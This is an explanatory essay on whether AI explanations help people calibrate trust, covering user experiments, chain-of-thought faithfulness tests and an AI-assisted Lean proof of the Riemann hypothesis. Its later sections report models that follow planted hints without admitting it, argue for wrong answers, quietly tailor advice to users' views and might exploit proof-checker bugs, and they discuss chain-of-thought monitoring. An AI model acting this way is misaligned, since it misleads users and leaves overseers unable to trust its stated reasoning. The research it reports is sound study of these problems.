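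This account fits the two experiments above. A clinician who sees a highlighted X-ray still has to read the X-ray. Mishra and colleagues point out that the explanations in the used-car experiment described how the AI had reached its advice but provided no further evidence about the car. They cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they were studying the model instead of the case. This casts doubt on the idea that a readable model will protect its everyday users as well as the developers who inspect it.

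Some explanations make an AI's answer easy to check. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded 23 experienced trivia players competing in teams alongside 16 AI systems. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon, with 93 per cent confidence. Its explanation used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. The players could check this in seconds, since boron is element 5, fluorine is element 9 and element 7 is nitrogen. They kept their own answer of nitrogen, which was correct.

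Teams were 12 per cent better at abandoning wrong answers when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, which players could compare with the question itself. But the researchers observed this pattern in recordings and did not vary the explanations, so AIs that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

The players did not always look for the right things. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and compared those that predicted whether an answer was correct with those that predicted whether players chose it. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs of a correct answer, but players responded more to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top for both. A team can check a cited clue even if the explanation does not describe what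 actually produced the answer.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they can accept an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos called such devices "cognitive forcing functions" and reported in 2021 that they can work. Mishra and colleagues note that they require more effort. Unlike an explanation, which makes checking easier in the example above, a forcing function makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking.

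People may dislike the designs that best help them catch AI errors. Afroogh and colleagues quote an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, "people performed best in conditions that they preferred and trusted the least". A company that chose the design users trusted most would have rejected the one that helped them most when the AI was wrong.

The trivia teams had to agree on an answer before they saw what their two AI teammates suggested. Their own answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate's 59.4 per cent, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time. They gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where they could have. These results are much better than those with used cars, but they can't all be credited to answering first, because the players were experts competing to win, their strengths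 differed from the AIs', and there was no comparison group that saw the advice straight away.

Answering first can also make people attached to their answer. Overall, when the teams were wrong and an AI was right, they almost always adopted the AI's answer. But when one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other was right, they failed to switch 64.5 per cent of the time. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis might likewise treat an AI that agrees as confirmation and one that disagrees as faulty.

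### Confidence scores and known weaknesses

An explanation of an answer takes many words, but a system can show its confidence in the answer with one number. If the number is well calibrated, 70 per cent of the answers marked "70 per cent" are right. Calibrated trust requires this kind of information about each answer.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 80 are right. It states 96 per cent confidence in 50 of them, of which 48 are right, and 64 per cent confidence in the other 50, of which 32 are right. A user with time to check only half the answers can check the 50 with lower confidence and find 18 of the 20 errors. Someone who checked half at random would find 10 on average. An explanation that was equally convincing for every answer would not help the user choose which ones to check.

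Mishra and colleagues cite several experiments in which people were better at telling right advice from wrong when they saw how likely it was to be correct or how uncertain the AI was. Pooled results are less encouraging. According to Berger and colleagues, Vaccaro's team found that neither confidence scores nor explanations led people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. Haag counted some studies that included confidence scores as advice without explanations, so the small effect of 0.09 partly measures what explanations add to those scores.

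Confidence scores are useful only if they are accurate, and the scores in the trivia tournaments were not. When teams based their choice on confidence, they were right 52.3 per cent of the time. Different people had built the AIs, and a score of 90 per cent from one did not mean the same as 90 per cent from another. The AI that answered carbon was more confident than the one that correctly answered nitrogen. Another, asked about a work featuring a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, answered Willy Wonka with 90 per cent confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

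Even a well-calibrated confidence score cannot reveal an error that does not show up in the data. The pneumonia model's predictions for patients with asthma matched the records, so its confidence would have looked justified. Explanations have an advantage over confidence scores here if they state the model's reasons clearly enough for a doctor to object.

An explanation can also describe where a system tends to fail. Tobias Rieger and colleagues reported in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance with it in a control task. A doctor who knows that a model does badly on a certain kind of X-ray, for example, can tell which patients to examine more carefully without having to interpret a new explanation for each one.

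People can learn these limits by watching. In another part of the trivia tournaments, AI teammates could answer questions on their own and lose points for the team, unless the players muted them. Teams muted them more often on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music, and eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting. But in 73 per cent of cases they muted an AI later than would have been best, often after it had lost them points.

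The teams also got better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1 per cent of the time early on and 75.0 per cent by the end. Berger and colleagues think most experiments prevent this kind of learning, but here it happened within a few rounds of play.

### Whether calibration by explanation is a false assumption

Afroogh and colleagues, about 50 researchers in all, list five assumptions of explainable AI that they consider false, including the idea that explanations can calibrate trust. They are criticizing explanations added afterwards to models too complicated to follow. They argue that users treat such an explanation as a general sign of competence, without judging what it says, and so trust the system more even when it is wrong.

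They also argue that an explanation that describes a complicated model faithfully will be too complicated for most users, while one simple enough to understand will leave out or misstate much of what the model did. They would rather have experts test and certify AI systems, as happens with medicines. Doctors have safely used paracetamol for decades because trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

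The Jabbour trial supports them, although not quite in the way they present it. They cite the finding that a biased model with explanations lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points. Without explanations it lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, so the figure doesn't show that explanations reduced accuracy further. The trial does show that clinicians could not use the highlights to catch the bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the researchers' view that clinicians may be unable to act as a failsafe against flawed AI. Testing the model on overweight patients would probably have exposed its bias before any clinician used it.

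Critics of explanations still need to account for some positive results. Explanations improved decisions about used cars without measurably reducing how often people overrode wrong advice. In the trivia tournaments, citing clues was associated with better choices, and explanations seem to help more when people get feedback. Mishra and colleagues also mention an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation improved calibration by making people rely less on wrong answers specifically.

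The critics have a reasonable answer to most of these. The improvement with used cars may have come from people accepting more advice from a system that was usually right. Feedback and cited clues are ways of verifying an answer, and Afroogh and colleagues recommend verification. They also suggest prompting users to ask why a recommendation might be wrong. But if an explanation helps someone verify an answer, it is odd to call it a false assumption that explanations help users calibrate their trust. That assumption is false when users only read the explanation, but more plausible when they can check it against the case.

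Certification cannot entirely replace this kind of checking. Even if a hospital established that a model was right for 90 per cent of its patients, including those who are overweight or over 80, a doctor would still not know which patients were in the other 10 per cent. A confidence score might narrow the search, but to find the error, the doctor would need something to compare with the patient, such as a test result the model had misread or a symptom it had left out.

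## Language models that explain their own answers

In the Jabbour trial, the researchers applied a separate method to the model's predictions to produce the highlights that clinicians saw on X-rays. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types, writes both the answer and the reasons for it. It can write fluent reasons of any length as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

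Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. It says no, because Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 440 million. These are good reasons to believe the answer, but they don't tell the user how the program reached it, and the program may never have compared the two populations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, took its replies as fairly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three of the more knowledgeable participants strongly disagreed, including one who said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

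*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities that many of these users treated as one. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them do what they want to do, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. Experiments on users can show whether explanations are plausible and useful, but finding out whether they are faithful requires experiments on the model.

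### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or trivia, with the model's answer and usually its explanation. Most participants didn't know enough to answer the academic questions themselves, so they had to rely on what the model had written. The researchers also recorded the probability the model internally assigned to each answer, which users don't normally see.

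The table shows how well each of these separated right answers from wrong ones when the model explained itself in its usual way. Each figure is an AUC, which here means the chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one.

| Model | Model's internal probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

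The models' internal probabilities thus indicated fairly well which answers were wrong, but people reading the explanations got very little of this information.

The researchers varied the length of the explanations shown to other participants. Some ran to about a hundred words, while others were a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident in answers with long explanations, but they were no better at telling which of those answers were right. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical analysis suggests this difference was not real.

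Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded, and people gave lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure". In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy and they were better at spotting wrong answers. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help much if you don't have a better one. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

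These models are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models found hard, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. People using a current model would see far fewer wrong answers, but the remaining errors might be no easier to spot, particularly if the newer model also writes better.

### Sources and contradictions

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers from an imaginary language model called Theta. Half the answers were right. Some came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

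| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

People who saw only the answer did worse than chance, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what an explanation is supposed to do.

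Explanations may still be worth including. Adding one to the sources led people to make 6.5 more correct decisions per 100 when the system's answer was right and 8.7 fewer per 100 when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a better system, they would make more correct decisions with both than with sources alone once the system was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. With a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would make 74 per cent of decisions correctly with both and 69 per cent with sources alone, but they would still accept more of the wrong answers with both.

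Some of the wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half. People accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. So contradictions put some people on their guard, but most still accepted an answer that simple arithmetic would have refuted. Only three questions produced such contradictions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

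Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, those who had opened a source were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who could have opened one but didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, and even they usually answered incorrectly when the model was wrong. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. A list of invented or irrelevant links might make an answer look well supported to someone who does not open them.

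### Trusting less and reading more

People look at evidence much more often when it is on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A small language model gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could open two documents in the same window, and they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. A third also saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage.

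Participants used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. The gap is far wider than any in the Theta experiment, but the two are not strictly comparable because undecided participants could ask for more research instead of choosing yes or no. The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to how often participants used the verdicts. Nearly two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

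Participants read less when they were given explanations. Those without explanations opened all the documents 83 per cent of the time, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had them. An explanation that summarises the evidence saves time but leaves the reader dependent on the model's summary.

People who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation was modest, at −0.29, so differences in trust accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in how often people used the evidence. Warren and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some participants may have lost trust because of what they read. But if low trust led people to read the evidence, an explanation that raises trust could make them less likely to check whether the system deserves it.

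### How often people change their minds

Unlike these experiments, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. In the study, 283 people predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and decided again. The AI, which was right 73 per cent of the time, was a simple prediction tool rather than a language model, but some participants got its reasons in prose, as a language model would give them.

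When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their minds 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell to a limited extent when the AI was right, and their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent.

Prose was the most persuasive format, especially for people with no experience of AI. When the AI gave its reasons in prose, these people switched 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 73 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they followed it almost regardless of whether it was correct. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51 and 37 per cent. Highlighting the same kind of information in the table of data had no clear effect on how often people switched. Spillner and colleagues did not plan the comparison in advance, and they tested prose in a later round with a different AI, which might explain some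 of the difference between formats.

Many participants cannot have read the explanations closely. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in the explanation, and 87 per cent of people missed it. The AI had agreed with their first choice, so they had little reason to read on. People spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Explanations are therefore a poor safeguard when the user and the AI make the same mistake.

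### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model's explanation shows readers how it reached its answer only if the explanation is faithful. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed how much a simple explanation can differ from the process it describes. They traced which parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku became active when it added 36 and 59, and how those parts influenced one another.

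The model used two processes at once. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the final digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and that was the model's answer. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers had found no such procedure in the trace.

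The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method, but it learned to add by whatever means produced the right digits. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the calculation, so the two could differ without any deception.

The explanation is a valid and easily checked argument that the sum is 95, but it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer, so it would mislead anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes. Someone who believed it would expect errors in carrying. The real process would presumably fail when the rough estimate was too far out, giving an answer such as 85 or 105, with the last digit correct.

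### Testing faithfulness with a hint

Researchers can rarely trace an answer in this much detail, so they usually test faithfulness by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasons mention it. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the reasons mention the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness rate is 25 per cent. The other 60 answers do not count because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

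*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a version that uses posts from people asking whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and added one sentence saying that an expert disagreed. In some cases, that sentence reversed the model's verdict.

Most of these tests examine the "chain of thought", the working that many current models write out before they answer. In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of two such models. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The rates were this low even though a model can use its chain of thought to reach the answer, which might be expected to make it more faithful than an explanation written afterwards. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average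 than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. People in the Steyvers experiment had more confidence in longer explanations, which in this test were more often the ones that omitted the hint.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the models for giving those answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the hint is that fish increases the risk of cancer, and the model writes a long argument that it does.

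### Newer models and stricter judges

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download and run, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases overall, but the rate ranged from 40 per cent for one model to 90 per cent for another. It was not consistently higher for bigger models.

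These rates look much better than those of 2025, but R1, which was in both tests, rose from 39 to 75 per cent. Young suggests that this was partly because his hints were more explicit, and that the company may have updated the model. The results also depend on the judge. The table gives his results for five kinds of hint from two judges: a language model that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a program that searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to three language models.

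| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single model | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer earlier | 36% | 69% |
| A professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's hidden data give this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79% | 88% |

The two judges disagreed most about the professor. The chain of thought nearly always mentioned him, which was enough for the word search, but often didn't present his opinion as a reason for the answer. Whether such a text counts as faithful depends on how strict the standard is. A reader who noticed the mention might well suspect that the professor influenced the answer, although a literal reading of the text would not suggest it.

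Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for the telltale words, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, referred to the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Word searches are crude, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation. Several companies show their customers only a summary of a model's chain of thought, so the part that users read may be the less informative one.

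Real users also influence answers without meaning to. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's opinions and asked for advice on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. They checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the user's opinions came from a retrieved document, such as an email, than when they were in the user's own message. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the opinions. An assistant with access to someone's email could therefore tell them what they want to hear, and its reasoning would be least likely to reveal this when they had not mentioned their views themselves.

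### Objections to the hint test

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation leaves things out, and a model might use a hint such as a professor's opinion to choose which option to examine first, then accurately describe how it examined that option. This is a fair objection to treating the faithfulness rate as the share of reasoning that is true. It is less persuasive when the hint reversed the answer, because a reader asking why the model chose that answer would most want to know about the hint.

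Another objection is that quizzes with planted hints are artificial. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that its questions may have been too easy for the models to need a chain of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) addresses that point by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they carry through to what the model writes next. If an error makes no difference, the model was not relying on that reasoning. The paper's main claim is that the difficulty of the task affects whether the model relies on its reasoning.

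This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that faithfulness was lower on harder questions. But a hint lets a model answer a hard question without working it out. When there is no hint, the model may have to write out the steps to solve a hard problem, and those steps then have to contain at least some of the reasoning that produced the answer.

### Predicting what would change an answer

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations by whether they let people predict which changes to a question would change the answer, a standard that needs no planted hints. In one case, the model Gemma was explaining code that picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. The result can be from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts.

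The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although the first was not a maximum. If those names had misled the model, changing them should remove the error. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. They still did not know what had happened inside the model, but they had an explanation a programmer could use.

The Court of Justice suggested much the same kind of explanation for CK's credit score. A complete investigation of one behaviour with such tests typically involves 5 to 15 altered prompts and costs about one or two dollars.

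Karvonen and colleagues asked a second AI to predict whether a given change would alter a model's behaviour. It did no better with three tools for reading the model's internal activity than when it saw only the conversation. Training models to predict how changes would affect their own answers worked better, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompt not used in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in open-ended prose gave mixed results. Developers may therefore find it easier to build a model that reliably predicts whether a change would have affected its answer than one that reliably explains its behaviour.

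### When an unfaithful reason is good enough

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans, and 100 refused applicants receive letters giving a short job history as the reason. The letters are clear, and every applicant does have a short job history. The lender then runs the applications again with different first names, repeating each one many times because the model's answers vary, and finds that 15 of the 100 would get the loan. Those 15 people can understand their letters and still not know why the lender refused them. One of them might stay in a job for two more years to qualify, even though the model would have approved the same application under a different name.

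The letters therefore cannot produce what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust. They are worse than the empty reasons in the experiments on official decisions, because an applicant can see that an empty reason explains nothing.

Defenders of such explanations can reply that people can check the reasons as arguments, wherever they came from. The school method of addition shows that 36 and 59 make 95, even though the model added them differently. A computer can check a formal proof without knowing how someone found it. When a question has a right answer and the reader can follow the argument, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

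But many decisions about people have no single right answer. Someone could write a sensible argument for either side of a quarrel between friends, or for approving or denying a borderline loan. A reader can check that the argument is sound without learning what influenced the decision, which might have been an expert's remark or a person's first name. Faithfulness matters most in these cases, but they are also where a fluent writer can most easily give a convincing explanation that isn't faithful.

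For questions of fact, users can check the answer in a source, such as a document that gives the population of Brazil, instead of relying on the model's account of itself. This works only if the sources are real and users open them, and the experiments suggest that more people will do so if the evidence is in the same window. But a refused applicant can't learn from a document whether or how the model used their name.

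Bowen Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't fully reflect the model's internal process. A mention of a stolen answer key is good evidence that something is wrong, though the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model behaved properly. Monitoring works better when someone can read many cases. Suppose a model uses a forbidden shortcut 20 times and each chain of thought has an independent 25 per cent chance of mentioning it. An auditor who reads all 20 has a 99.7 per cent chance of finding at least one mention. After training that rewarded them for following wrong hints, Anthropic's models mostly mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. At a rate of 2 per cent, the auditor's chance falls to 33 per cent. An applicant who sees only the reasoning in their own case would have only a 25 or 2 per cent chance of finding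 a mention, depending on the rate.

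## Trusting a computer-checked proof without understanding it

An applicant refused a loan needs to know what influenced the lender's model, but someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore who or what wrote the proof and how they found it, as long as every step follows from earlier ones. In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of their most famous open problem on these grounds, although a language model had done much of the work and nobody could explain the argument from beginning to end.

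### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. If true, it limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For primes below a million, the estimate is 78,628, and a formula that Lowell Schoenfeld published in 1976 shows that, if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 550. The actual count is 78,498. Anyone with a computer can count that far, but the hypothesis would give the same kind of guarantee for numbers too large to count up to.

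On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified problem, and he steered the work towards a similar situation in the real one. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and credited Claude with proposing a chain of constructions called theta lifts. The chain's length grows like the square root of the range of numbers under study, so numbers up to a million need a chain of roughly a thousand.

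Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. It contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments, according to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. A prose version runs to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

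### How a computer checks a proof

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that a computer usually checks them. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. Given "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", the kernel will accept "12 is even". It will reject "14 is even", which is true but does not follow from those two statements. Checking steps this way takes no insight into why the author chose them, so a proof that is far too long for a person to read can still pass.

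Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. The post listed four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, especially one generated by AI. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four. The developers of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had spent the day testing the proof.

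| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what the Riemann hypothesis says? | The proof uses the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

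Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check of the proof. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they used no extra assumptions. A second kernel, written by other programmers, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Alpöge's employer, but the verdict came from the kernels rather than from Claude, and other people reached it on their own machines.

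On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it.

### What people still have to trust

Anyone who accepts the theorem because of these checks is trusting the kernels, the axioms and the formal statement. The statement is the easiest of these to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another such cube. Buzzard's post gives a version in Lean that looks right but allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. The false statement still compiles, but the mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous, since the proof would succeed.

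There is little risk of this with the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument. Other theorems are harder to state. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. An AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

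Lean can also check the code that accompanies a paper without checking the paper itself. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a similar complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no written version.

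Kernels can have bugs as well. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding these bugs, and people began to worry that an AI asked for a proof might exploit one instead. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers in the hope that they don't share a bug, but programmers who follow the same design can make the same mistake. Breitner therefore wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

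A mathematician can accept the theorem without trusting Alpöge or Claude. Alpöge made his announcement a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut and denies the cynical interpretation of the timing, but his honesty about that doesn't affect the proof's validity. If an AI wrote 1,000 attempted proofs and only one was valid, a sound kernel would reject the other 999, and the valid one would be as certain as if the AI had never made a mistake. People can therefore trust an output much more than the system that produced it. Trust in this proof is also warranted in the sense that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, because the kernels would have rejected it if any step had been invalid.

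Most people who believe the theorem have not run a kernel and are taking the communities' word for it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think this loses something special about proof, because a mathematician can in principle work through a traditional proof alone and end up with reasons that don't depend on trusting anyone, whereas nobody can read 17 million lines. They are right about experts, but the difference is smaller for laypeople, who could not have followed a conventional proof of this theorem and would have relied on experts anyway. Rerunning the check also takes less expertise than following the argument, though it can take a lot of hardware. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on an earlier AI-generated proof of 13 million lines, and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

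A proof can be readable and still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Within a day, mathematicians had good reason to accept the proof Alpöge announced, which nobody could read, but not Masullo's readable one. The comparison is a little unfair, because Masullo's draft was unfinished and Vakil had posted it a year early.

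### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

A simpler theorem shows the difference between confirming a result and understanding why it is true. Adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square: 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A computer can confirm the general rule by algebra. But someone who starts with one dot and keeps adding L-shaped borders to make larger squares can see why the rule holds, because each border needs two more dots than the last. Mathematicians have confirmation of the Riemann hypothesis but still lack that kind of explanation. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

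The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent over a thousand hours confirming that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing a fifth colour, so no such map exists. Many mathematicians were unhappy with this proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the result changed the meaning of "proof", because believing it depended partly on a computer experiment. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005 that dealt with doubts about the original program, but it still went through hundreds of cases.

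In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought the purpose of mathematics was to advance that understanding, and his own career had taught him that proving theorems might not be enough. As a young man he proved so much about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, that other people left the field, partly because his papers did little to help them learn what he knew. Later he put more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and proved fewer theorems himself.

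By Thurston's standard, the Riemann proof is worse than the four-colour proof, although the evidence that it is correct is much better. Appel and Haken could explain their strategy in a lecture, and the computer only worked through the cases. People don't yet understand the strategy of the Riemann proof. This matters more for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians already believed it, and many had hoped mainly for new ideas from a proof. The proof is still very useful without that understanding, because thousands of published results that assumed the hypothesis now hold unconditionally.

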